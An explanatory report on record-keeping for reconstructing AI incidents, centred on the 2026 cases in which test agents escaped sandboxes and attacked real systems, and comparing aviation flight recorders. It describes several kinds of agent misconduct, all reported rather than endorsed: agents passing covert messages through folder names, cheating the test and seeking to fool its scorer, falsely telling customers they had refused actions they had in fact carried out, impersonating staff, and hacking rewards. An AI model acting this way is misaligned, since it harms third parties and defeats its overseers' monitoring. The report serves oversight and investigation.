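# What records AI developers should keep so that outsiders can later reconstruct a system's behaviour

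## What does it take to reconstruct what an AI system did?

Reconstructing an AI system's behaviour means working out afterwards what the system did and what led to it. People attempt this when they know or suspect that a system has caused harm, or when they want to check a claim by its developers. They can use only the records someone kept of the system's inputs, the text it produced, the actions it took, its settings at the time, and how its developers built and tested it.

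The developer is the organisation that trains a model or builds a system around it. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system to use, such as a bank, and it may have built none of it. An assessor is anyone outside the developer's team who later judges the system, such as an accident investigator, an auditor or a court.

### How a model comes to act

Most current AI systems are built around a language model, a mathematical function that takes text and computes how likely each possible next fragment is. Software picks a fragment, adds it to the text and runs the function again, so the answer builds up piece by piece. The output depends on the input text and on the model's weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training.

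On its own, a model only produces text. The software that connects it to the world is the scaffold, which many papers call a harness. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) gives the example of Claude Code, a programming product from the developer Anthropic, which is the harness around the model Claude. In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) built a simulated retail bank whose workings are easy to follow. Suppose a customer asks to withdraw from a loan agreement signed thirty days ago, but the bank's rules allow withdrawal only within fourteen days.

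1. The scaffold assembles one text for the model. It starts with the system prompt, a set of standing instructions (here the assistant's role, today's date and the bank's manual), and goes on to the customer's message and a description of the available tools.
2. The model produces its output. Many models first write a chain of thought, a stretch of reasoning that precedes the answer. Then comes a request for a tool, perhaps the one that looks up the loan.
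3. The scaffold reads the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the text.
4. The model runs again on the longer text. If the output is now a request for the tool that processes withdrawals, the scaffold carries it out, and the bank has cancelled a loan against its own rules.

The loop ends when the model produces a closing message or the scaffold reaches a limit, which was twenty steps in Huyut's basic version. A system that works through a task this way is called an agent.

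Any part of that chain could have caused the mistaken withdrawal. Perhaps the weights make the model bad at counting days, the scaffold left out the manual page with the fourteen-day rule, the lookup returned the wrong signing date, or nobody had built a check into the last step.

The scaffold's effect seems to vary widely. Huyut ran four models in five scaffolds on the same 156 cases. One model handled 93.6% of them correctly when a second copy of the model reviewed each action, but 82.1% when it had to search for the bank's manual instead of being given the full text. For another model, the scaffold made no detectable difference, though the difference in scaffold effects between models was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Huyut also cites an earlier study of six models in which the scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in measured safety. In contrast, *Towards Portable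 Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved about one of fifty programming tasks (2%) in one scaffold and six (12%) in another.

Success rates can also hide a scaffold's effect. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three scaffolds and found that success rates differed by at most eight percentage points, with most differences within the range of chance. But how the models failed depended on the scaffold. In one, both models tended to stop without a solution; in another, they more often submitted plausible but wrong work or ran out of turns. An assessor therefore cannot attribute an agent's wrong work to the model without knowing which scaffold it ran in. In Huyut's bank, by contrast, the rules that required date arithmetic failed in every scaffold, which suggests that the models caused those failures.

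In spring 2026, users complained for about six weeks that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from a session, and a line in the system prompt that capped the length of its messages. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the weights were unaffected, so here too, someone who had preserved only the weights would have found no change.

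### Four questions an assessor may ask

Asking what a system did tends to involve four separate questions, each of which needs different evidence. All four came up in September 2026, when Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

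Transcripts, the ordered records of single runs, showed most of what happened. For example, they showed that the model Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious package in a public software library and that fifteen outside systems had installed it. The relevant transcripts first had to be found, and Anthropic's initial search, which covered about 141,000, missed a set that contained the fourth incident.

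The misconfiguration explains how the models reached the internet, but not why they kept attacking despite plenty of evidence that the targets were real. To find out why, Anthropic read the chains of thought, re-ran the models from points partway through the transcripts with the evidence altered, and searched its training data. It found no single root cause.

To test whether the behaviour would happen again, Anthropic needed to be able to run the model. In a simulated copy of the scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these figures, which is reasonable because they come from a simulation of something that really happened.

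*Could the developer have foreseen it?* The answer depends on who knew what, and when. Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning of misalignment this severe, though earlier documents about its models had described milder forms of the same behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July 2026 after deliberately giving agents open internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff had judged that risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit the judgement quickly enough as capabilities grew. That fact is not in any transcript, but comes from what *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) calls the organisational context: lists of the risks an organisation assumed, the safeguards it documented and the approvals it gave.

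| Question | Records that help to answer it |
|---|---|
| What happened? | Transcripts; logs of every tool call and its result, with times; logs from the outside systems affected |
| Why did it happen? | The system prompt and settings in force; chains of thought; scaffold code; dated lists of changes; training records |
| Would it happen again? | A saved copy of the weights, with the scaffold, tools and settings needed to run it |
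| Could the developer have foreseen it? | Earlier test results and near misses; risk assessments, warnings and approvals, all with dates |

Developers do not always ask the fourth question, whether they should have foreseen what happened. In July 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives the aims of the company's investigation as reconstructing the agents' activity, understanding why safeguards failed and preventing a recurrence. Those aims do not include determining whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack, which is probably the question a court would care about most.

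### Records and reports

A record is evidence captured when something happened, while a report is an account someone writes afterwards, choosing what to include. Transcripts and logs are records. An incident summary is a report, and so is a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and known weaknesses.

Anthropic's incidents show what can go wrong when only the report is public. On 30 July the company described the first three as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly referred to the internet as a simulation in their chains of thought. By September, after a fuller analysis of the same transcripts, it had concluded that the models had leaned towards that interpretation despite considerable evidence against it. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on Claude's own statements.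 Readers who had only the July report could not have found the mistake. Anthropic has since released the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can analyse it themselves.

System cards also describe a model in general, usually before an incident, whereas the incident concerns one run, in one scaffold, with one set of inputs. They rely on test scores too, which leave out most of what an assessor would want to know. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that an agent that reasons about deceiving its evaluators but then answers honestly gets the same result as one that never reasons about deceiving them.

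Public notices about a specific incident tend to describe what happened but not how or why. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) examines EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let hidden instructions in an email make the assistant disclose private data. The public advisories described what happened. Ezell and colleagues write that, to establish how and why, investigators would need the email as the system received it, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning, and documentation of the defences before and after the repair.

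Even within a single run, some of the text is closer to a report of what the agent did. In an exploratory part of Huyut's study, in 26% of rule violations the agent sent the customer a message denying the action it had just carried out. Anyone reading only the conversation would have counted these cases as correct refusals. The log of executed tool calls showed that the agent had carried out the action, and Huyut recommends that banks use that log to test conduct.

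### Who the assessors are

Safety investigators look for causes, whether or not anyone is to blame. After the Hugging Face attack, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research took on this role. They worked at OpenAI's offices from about 1,300 transcripts and a store of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted. OpenAI's 37-page report and the outside investigators' 91-page report came out on the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The two reports rest on overlapping evidence, but neither is an audit of the other, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that confirming the claims in OpenAI's report was outside its scope.

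An auditor checks a developer's claims against its practice. This requires the claims as they stood at the time and records from days when nothing went wrong, because a promise to review every risky test, for example, is hard to verify from accident files alone.

To settle responsibility, courts ask who did what, who knew, and whether the evidence will survive a challenge from the other side. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), this requires three things that ordinary debugging does not: proof that nobody has altered the evidence, findings that others can reproduce, and a record of who has handled the material. Regulators may need evidence of the same standard when they enforce a rule.

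Researchers usually prefer many comparable cases to one complete file. Insurers have also begun to take an interest. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that insurers encourage or provide an "autopsy" after an incident, covering inputs, tool calls and branching decisions, and the choices of the organisation behind them.

These needs differ in practice. A frank summary of causes with the names removed may be enough for other developers to avoid the same mistake, but it would be of little use in a lawsuit. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026), which drew on 23 experts, found that the precise goal of incident reporting remains undefined and could include documentation, reproduction, audit, liability and legal proof. Developers therefore have to decide what to keep without knowing which assessor will examine the records, if any.

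### Why AI is harder to reconstruct than ordinary software

In ordinary software, a programmer wrote the instruction that failed, and another programmer can usually find it. This was true of one of the three Claude Code faults, in which code cleared old reasoning from a session on every turn when it should have done so only once. The bug had passed human and automated reviews, and Anthropic took more than a week to track it down, but there was a faulty piece of code to find and repair. Mythos 5's conduct came from training and is spread across the model's weights, so there is no comparable piece of code to find. Anthropic could not identify the cause even with its training data and a series of its earlier models to compare.

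The same input can also give different outputs, partly because software usually picks each fragment of text with some randomness. One of the models in Anthropic's incidents broke off its attack after concluding in its reasoning that the target was real. When Anthropic re-ran it from points in that transcript, it continued the attack most of the time. The transcript accurately recorded the run but didn't show how the model usually behaved from those points. At AISI, 10 of 122 runs of one exercise led to unsanctioned action, and someone who read only a few transcripts from the other 112 would have seen no sign of a problem.

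Frequent changes to a system also make its behaviour harder to reconstruct. The Claude Code changes reached different groups of users on different dates, so the complaints looked inconsistent, and Anthropic at first had trouble telling them from the normal variation in feedback. An assessor working months later has to know which version a given person was using at a given time. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that a provider may update or withdraw a model without notice between the incident and the inquiry, in which case the system that caused the harm no longer exists.

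Different organisations also hold different parts of the evidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical case in which a financial firm deploys another company's agent, and the agent starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm has the prompts, the tool logs and the store of documents the agent consulted, and can show that a corrupted document does not by itself reproduce the behaviour. Only the model's provider can examine the training data, where it finds poisoned examples. The regulator starts with the harmful outputs and whatever the others hand over, and later learns that the provider has already updated the model. The provider reaches its conclusion with high confidence, the firm with medium confidence and the regulator with low confidence.

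Weights and training data can survive for years, but they normally stay with the developer. The text that the scaffold assembled for the model is often the best guide to why the model produced a particular action, but it is usually lost once the request ends unless somebody has arranged to log it. An assessor cannot count on recreating that text from the developer's test files. Agents combine tools, data and other agents as they run, and Pustozerova and colleagues observe that the conditions behind an incident may never have existed during testing.

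## What could investigators establish from the records of the AI incidents of 2026?

The attack on Hugging Face is a good case for judging what records can show, because outsiders could read most of the relevant ones. OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an AI has to break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a secret string as proof. OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, a closed environment that should have kept it off the internet and away from other agents. But all the agents could reach Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, and some found that they could leave one another messages there by creating folders with long names. Hundreds of agents worked together to cheat on the test, got onto the internet through Artifactory, and broke into Hugging Face's servers between 11 and 13 July 2026.

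### What the investigators had to work with

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They obtained about 1,300 transcripts containing the models' raw chains of thought, which are the reasoning as the models wrote it rather than a summary. They also had a copy of the message board, with its 70,000 messages and files, and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers, who answered their questions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and it estimates that the analysis used about $400,000 of credits.

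On their first visit, the investigators had only about 80 transcripts, and then some 200 more, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much these left out, the investigators later drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the author of only three. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then collected 1,196 transcripts with a simple search for the board's name and invited the investigators back. This time they traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that had posted them, and METR estimates that the final set covers a bit over 90% of the activity.

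The agents had left traces in two places, so the investigators could use one set of records to find gaps in the other. Nobody could have run this check on the transcripts alone.

When the investigators had only the smaller set, they also mistook the word PHASEONE, which appeared throughout the messages, for a stage in some joint project. From the fuller set they learned that it was the name of an agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments to others.

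### Sequence, coordination and motive

METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so comparing the two timelines gives some idea of how reliable they are.

| Event (times in UTC) | METR | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials and shares them | 10 July, about 09:40 | 10 July, 09:41 |
| A malicious dataset makes a Hugging Face server disclose internal data | 11 July, about 04:40 | 11 July, 04:38 |
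| An agent runs its own commands on a Hugging Face server | 11 July, about 16:00 | 11 July, 16:07 |

The times in METR's and OpenAI's accounts agree to within minutes. This is encouraging, but the accounts aren't fully independent, because METR took some technical details of the attack from timelines by OpenAI and Hugging Face. They also differ on smaller points, such as how many working credentials the agent found, which METR puts at two and OpenAI at 14.

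OpenAI and METR disagree more about when the message board started. OpenAI dates the first message to 16:01 on 8 July, when an agent created a folder in the store. METR dates the first message on the main board to about 23:00, and says the agent that wrote it had discovered how to create folders seven hours earlier and had been making test entries. OpenAI's first message may well be one of those tests. If so, the server's log gave the right time for the folder, but investigators needed the agent's chain of thought to establish what the folder was for.

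About 1,200 agents posted on the board, and roughly 700 took part in the attack. They set up mailboxes, split files into thousands of pieces to send them, and adopted words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with one another. Because the investigators could match messages to transcripts, they could follow a single idea from agent to agent. One agent proposed leaving behind a script that, after the agent shut down, would report to the board on whatever program checked its flag. PHASEONE later assigned other agents to pursue this, and they recruited agents with little budget left. One recruit, with help from several others, sent back the beginning of the command that started the scorer. The messages show who asked whom to do what, and the chains of thought show that agents took part while reasoning that they would gain nothing themselves, and that some hesitated to give up their remaining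 budget.

Outsiders most wanted to know why the model had acted as it did. Three days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported calls for the company to explain how the model had rationalised its behaviour. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions, saying the company was still investigating.

The two August reports differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes agents that looked for solutions to their tasks online and tried to steal them from Hugging Face, while METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to calculate the flag for any task. But their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way, so they looked for clues about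 how to fool it. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the calculated flag would have been enough.

METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The model tagged 97 as interested in the scorer. It classified that as the main motive of around 60 agents, and getting solutions or other agents' transcripts as the main motive of roughly 30. The categories overlap, and the investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail. Still, METR's reading seems better supported, since agents that already have the answer have little reason to steal it. The difference matters in practice because keeping solutions off the internet might stop an agent that is looking for answers, but would do little about one that is trying to deceive its examiner.

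The transcripts also show that agents often reasoned that the attack was outside their task and went ahead anyway. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that actually alerted one.

That agent may have been right about its task. OpenAI reviewed the results of many earlier attempts and found 198 tasks, out of 898 in the test, that no model had ever solved. It reported that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. This is probably the best evidence of what triggered the incident, and it came from records of ordinary test runs, most of which had nothing to do with the attack.

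### What they could not establish

Some evidence was missing. The agents also communicated in other parts of Artifactory, on an outside storage service and through Hugging Face itself, and the copy of the main board contains none of those messages. Many transcripts have gaps because an agent's virtual computer had reset and wiped its recent activity, and others break off early. At about 01:30 on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack that the investigators had identified. METR suspects that some outside process killed them but does not know, so it cannot explain why the attack began to wind down.

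OpenAI made its copy of the board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered the messages in any way that matters, but can't rule it out. Around 7% of the transcripts contain tool calls that the agents faked, apparently as experiments.

The times in METR's timeline are reconstructions. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for the actions in between, and OpenAI said that it could not feasibly add them in the time available. The investigators found moments when an agent saw the time, for instance by asking its computer for the date, and estimated the other times from those. They tested the method by hiding known times and predicting them. Across about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the predictions were within five minutes.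 However, known times tend to cluster, so the test is much less informative about stretches that contain few of them, and the worst prediction was off by about nine hours. The method is good enough for the table above, but probably not for deciding which of two agents had an idea first. OpenAI was able to look up exact times for 20 actions as a check, so the information existed outside the transcripts.

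The records were also difficult to read in full. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, so the investigators delegated most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. That model was also one of the two that had carried out the attack, though it powered only about 5% of the attacking agents. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages. They missed a large amount of data when preparing one chart, and one of them made up differences between two sets of transcripts.

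The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocuous description, and the analysis agent's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, since other agents on the board had approved the submission. METR found no sign that the model had lied in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie. The alternative to using analysis agents was to read a small fraction of the material by hand, and METR is surely right that it could not have done a similar investigation that way in six days.

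The investigators also had no access to the internal research model that ran about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had trained this model to be highly persistent, and after the incident it deactivated and encrypted the model and closed it to researchers. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the team from rerunning the same situation with one detail changed, as Anthropic and AISI did after their own incidents. The transcripts show what the agents did when many of them had impossible tasks and a shared message board. Nobody knows whether they would have attacked without the board, or done something worse given the chance.

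### What happened to the earlier message board

Before the July board, the agents had used an earlier one, leaving notes for one another in Artifactory since May. It is unclear whether those notes survive. OpenAI switched to a fresh installation of Artifactory on 6 July, and METR reports that OpenAI said this erased all the messages on the old board. But OpenAI also says that it took the compromised installation offline on 5 July and preserved its storage.

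Both statements can be true. The new installation would have started empty, while the old messages survived on a disk the agents could no longer reach. OpenAI's report quotes a note from 12 May and dates it to the minute, so some record of that period evidently survives, either on the old disk or in the agents' transcripts. The outside investigators read only one transcript from before 6 July, had no messages from the ten days before the switch, and relied on OpenAI's assurance that no critical step was missing.

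When OpenAI made the switch, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or understand its significance, but an internal team had seen an agent using a message board in late May. On 27 June, staff following up a security alert traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as an improvised message board, and the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run. These facts come from OpenAI, which concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. A harsher commentary on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, points out that on several occasions a team saw what the agents were doing and decided not to intervene or escalate.

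An assessor who wanted to know whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack would start with the alert, the advice and the names of those who received it. OpenAI has published only a summary of these records. If it kept the old storage, it did so before the people in charge understood what was on it. That is a good reason to preserve a compromised system before anyone knows whether it will matter.

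### OpenAI's openness and its terms

METR praises OpenAI's cooperation, especially the unredacted transcripts, the unusually high limits on how fast the team could run its analysis, and the staff who answered questions during a busy period. It calls the exercise an excellent precedent. Much of this praise seems deserved, because few companies would invite outsiders back to strengthen a report about their own failure. The original plan was a single two-day visit, and OpenAI arranged the other two visits after the investigators wrote in their drafts that the data might be incomplete.

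The two sides limited the investigation to seven questions about matters such as the agents' instructions, reasoning and collaboration, although the investigators' access was broader. Everything else was out of scope, including how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the break-in had gone and whether the company had investigated it properly.

OpenAI also chose the dates that investigators could examine. Fortune reported that they could look only at events from 7 to 13 July. The formal period began on 26 June, but virtually every transcript they read was from 7 July or later. Both periods left out the training runs in May, when the agents began leaving notes, and the days up to 19 July, when agents broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure.

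OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the text. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from chains of thought. OpenAI allowed them to publish 30, and the rest are paraphrased. OpenAI also removed some context about how the main model was trained. METR states that, apart from the cuts marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, but readers can't check this against the private report.

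More troublingly, METR writes in a footnote to the report that the investigators knew a critical report might discourage other companies from allowing outside investigations, and that this affected judgement calls in the drafting and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions and deserves credit for disclosing this. But the same pressure will exist whenever the company under investigation decides whether an investigation takes place.

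### Searching old runs

After the attack, OpenAI reviewed the chains of thought, actions and final outputs from millions of stored training and test runs for similar behaviour, and found cases it had missed at the time. In one, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a way into the environment where the original was stored, copied it exactly, and received a reward for the result. In another, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the website offered no way to set one. The agent discovered that its browser had full control of the machine and used that to change the time.

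OpenAI reports that this sort of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply. These trends help explain where the July behaviour came from, a question METR's terms did not allow it to investigate. Outsiders cannot check the trends, though, because OpenAI published charts for parts of its training but not the runs behind them.

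It helped that OpenAI knew what to look for by the time of this search. This also made the stored runs valuable, because OpenAI would have found little if it had kept only the runs that someone flagged at the time. But a search can still miss things, as Anthropic's first one did.

The AI Incident Database's *AI agent system developers* page summarises one of the serious incidents that Anthropic found. The model Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real company whose web address matched that of a fictional target. It extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In four runs, the model carried on after recognising that the target was probably real. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 30 July, the day Anthropic disclosed it, so the public entry does not show when the attack took place.

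By late September the searches had grown much larger. Parekh (2026), in *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood*, cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of episodes. These are not necessarily break-ins, and many may turn out to be harmless. Even so, the incidents the companies have described in detail are probably a small part of what their records contain.

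A company can also find an incident and keep it to itself. In early September it emerged that OpenAI agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as another message board. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) says that OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months. The source Moody quotes describes the agents' edits in some detail. From 26 May, for example, some edits appeared under the name of the wiki's administrator, at one point through an account whose name replaced a Latin "e" with a nearly identical Cyrillic letter.

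### What the other party's records add

OpenAI needed information from Hugging Face to work out that its own agents had attacked the company. When Hugging Face announced on 16 July that autonomous agents had broken into its systems, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which the programmer Willison based on a conference talk by OpenAI, OpenAI discovered its role after contacting Hugging Face on 20 July about stolen credentials. The credentials had turned up in what OpenAI thought was a separate investigation, and it learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

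OpenAI adds that Hugging Face, in its own investigation, also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server, along with an outside storage account that the agents had used. OpenAI already had the transcripts, but only the victim's records showed whose systems the agents had broken into.

A smaller case from October 2026 involved the company Trajectory Labs and the research group Epoch AI. During an outside evaluation of a model's alignment, agents probed Epoch's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff. Epoch's incident report, *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, covers three separate events and states that the agents did not access any private data. Whoever runs an evaluation can see from the transcripts what an agent tried and what responses it received, but the site's owner can better check whether private data got out and recognise messages falsely signed with a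 colleague's name.

Website owners usually can't tell who sent an agent or what its instructions were. The research organisation Transluce has this problem when it documents agent activity on the public internet. An October entry in its *Incident Investigations* describes what may be agents searching historical newspapers across five archives, and lists the model and operator as unknown.

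## What do flight recorders, medical device files and trading records show about what to keep?

The investigators at OpenAI had to estimate when the agents took most of their actions, because the transcripts didn't give the times. Air accident investigators rarely have this problem. Regulators specify what an airliner must record, how often and how accurately, so investigators know roughly what evidence to expect. Trading firms and medical device makers work under similar rules.

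### What an airliner records

An airliner carries two recorders. The flight data recorder stores measurements, called parameters, such as altitude, airspeed and the positions of the controls. The cockpit voice recorder stores conversation, radio traffic and background noise. Investigators can often use the background noise to work out the engine speed or when a warning sounded.

The list of parameters that flight recorders must capture has grown for decades. Around 1960, American airliners recorded five: altitude, airspeed, heading, vertical acceleration and time. In 1987 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required 6, 11 or 17, depending on the aircraft's age. The current list, in the eCFR's *Digital flight data recorders for transport category airplanes*, has 91 entries, though some apply only to certain aircraft. A companion table sets the range, accuracy and sampling rate for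 each. For example, recorders must sample vertical acceleration eight times a second.

Some of this growth followed accidents. One Boeing 737 crashed in 1991 and another in 1994, killing all 157 people aboard the two aircraft, and neither flight recorder had stored the rudder's position. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, needed four and a half years to conclude that the second aircraft's rudder had most likely moved in the opposite direction to the pilots' command. After these accidents and several incidents, the FAA required 737s to record more parameters.

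Cost also shapes the list. Some entries are required only "when an information source is installed", so an airline need not add equipment just to produce the data. The list is therefore a compromise between what investigators want and what the aircraft already measures.

Flight recorders also have to survive a crash. Under the current industry standard, the memory must withstand an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity and an hour in a fire at 1,100 °C.

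Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which the UN's aviation agency ICAO maintains, the sole objective of an air accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Annex 13 also requires countries to protect cockpit recordings and witness statements from other uses, unless an authority decides that the case for disclosure outweighs the harm to future investigations. The reasoning is that people who fear punishment will tell investigators less. Police and courts can still establish liability through their own inquiries.

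### What was missing after Alaska Airlines flight 1282

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an opening some airlines use for an emergency exit, blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737-9 as Alaska Airlines flight 1282 climbed from Portland, Oregon. The crew landed safely, and eight people had minor injuries. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) concludes that the four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were already missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft.

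The flight data recorder yielded about 68 hours of data. The voice recorder also worked, but it kept only the last two hours and went on recording after the landing. Under Alaska's manual, pilots were supposed to stop it by pulling a circuit breaker, but they did not. By the time maintenance staff reached the aircraft, the oldest surviving audio was from about an hour and twenty minutes after the blowout.

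As a result, the NTSB could not tell whether noise alone had kept the captain and a flight attendant from speaking over the interphone, which they had tried to do several times. It therefore could not say whether to change equipment, procedures or training.

In 2017, an Air Canada jet approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway, descended to 100 feet and flew over two other aircraft. The recorder overwrote its data before the airline's officials learned how serious the incident was. After this near miss, the NTSB asked the FAA in October 2018 to require 25-hour recorders. The NTSB lists more than 20 investigations since then that suffered because a recorder had overwritten its data.

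An Act of Congress in 2024 and the FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) introduced the 25-hour requirement in the United States. It covers airliners built since 16 May 2025, and under the Act airlines must refit their existing ones by May 2030. Europe has required 25-hour recording on large new aircraft since 2021. The FAA estimates that a 25-hour recorder costs at most about $5,200 more than a two-hour one, and sometimes hardly more at all. Replacing the recorders in some 23,000 existing aircraft would cost about $582 million for the equipment alone. Longer recording is cheaper to design in from the start than to add later, and the same is probably true of logging in AI systems.

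Pilots and their unions objected to the longer recordings. Some feared that airlines would use them to discipline crews, or that crews would censor themselves, which could lead to accidents. The FAA answered that its rules forbid it to use a recording to fine pilots or act against their licences. It also said it has no control over what an airline does with a recording once the FAA returns it. The pilots' worry about their employers therefore seems justified, and the rule does not address it.

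The NTSB had to investigate work at Boeing's factory to find out why the bolts were missing. In September 2023, Boeing staff opened the plug so that a supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, could replace damaged rivets beside it. Boeing's procedures required a removal record, which would have listed the steps for refitting the plug and called for an inspection. Nobody created the record or inspected the plug, and someone closed it without the bolts.

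The NTSB interviewed 17 people from the production line, and none of them said they knew who had opened the plug. It reconstructed a timeline from emails, text messages, timecards, badge logs and photographs. The plug was open by 10:53 on 18 September and still open at 17:09 the next day. A photograph a worker sent at about 18:39 shows it closed, with no bolts in the three visible positions. Security video might have shown who closed it, but Boeing kept such video for only 30 days, and the blowout came more than three months later. Boeing keeps its production records for the life of the aircraft plus ten years, but nobody had made a record of opening the plug.

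Some of the paperwork that did exist was wrong. On 6 September, a Spirit mechanic and inspector signed that the rivets had been replaced. Boeing's inspectors caught the mistake the same day because they checked the rivets as well as the form, and they wrote that someone had "just painted over" them. Spirit later explained that the mechanic had confused the aircraft with another.

Data that the airline had collected for other reasons helped explain how the door plug could have crept upwards until it came free. An optional recorder held measurements from the last nine of the aircraft's 154 flights, and Boeing engineers used the vertical acceleration to estimate how far the load on the plug had dropped at times.

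The NTSB could not establish whether pressure on the workers had played a part. It had planned to survey Boeing's safety culture in October 2024, but a seven-week strike delayed the survey. The NTSB then cancelled it because the answers would no longer describe the factory as it was in September 2023.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) recommends aviation's documentation rules as a model for AI. One example is DO-178C, a standard that requires documents throughout the life of aircraft software so that outsiders can trace and audit how it was made. The recommendation is sensible, but a good rule can be hard to follow. Boeing had a good documentation rule at its factory, and the NTSB found that staff had trouble complying with it for at least ten years. The instructions were hard to use, and the training was poor. A developer that wants every change to a model recorded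 should probably have software do it rather than rely on staff to fill in a form.

Boeing took part in the NTSB's investigation, as companies usually do, because they know their products best. But it needed permission to publish what the investigation had learned. When Boeing told journalists in June 2024 which crew it believed had closed the door plug, the NTSB cut off its access to new investigative information. In the OpenAI investigation, OpenAI itself decided what the outside investigators could publish.

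### The last six seconds before the Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. A driver sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's final report reconstructs how the car's software detected and classified the woman, using data and a playback that Uber supplied. The car's radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. From 5.2 seconds before the impact, the classifications came from the car's lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

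| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
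| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's way |

The software predicted an object's path from its classification and its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the classification changed. It therefore repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new, stationary object. When a classification lasted a little longer, the software assumed she would travel along the lane with the traffic, as a vehicle or bicycle usually would. Either way, it did not predict that she would cross in front of the car.

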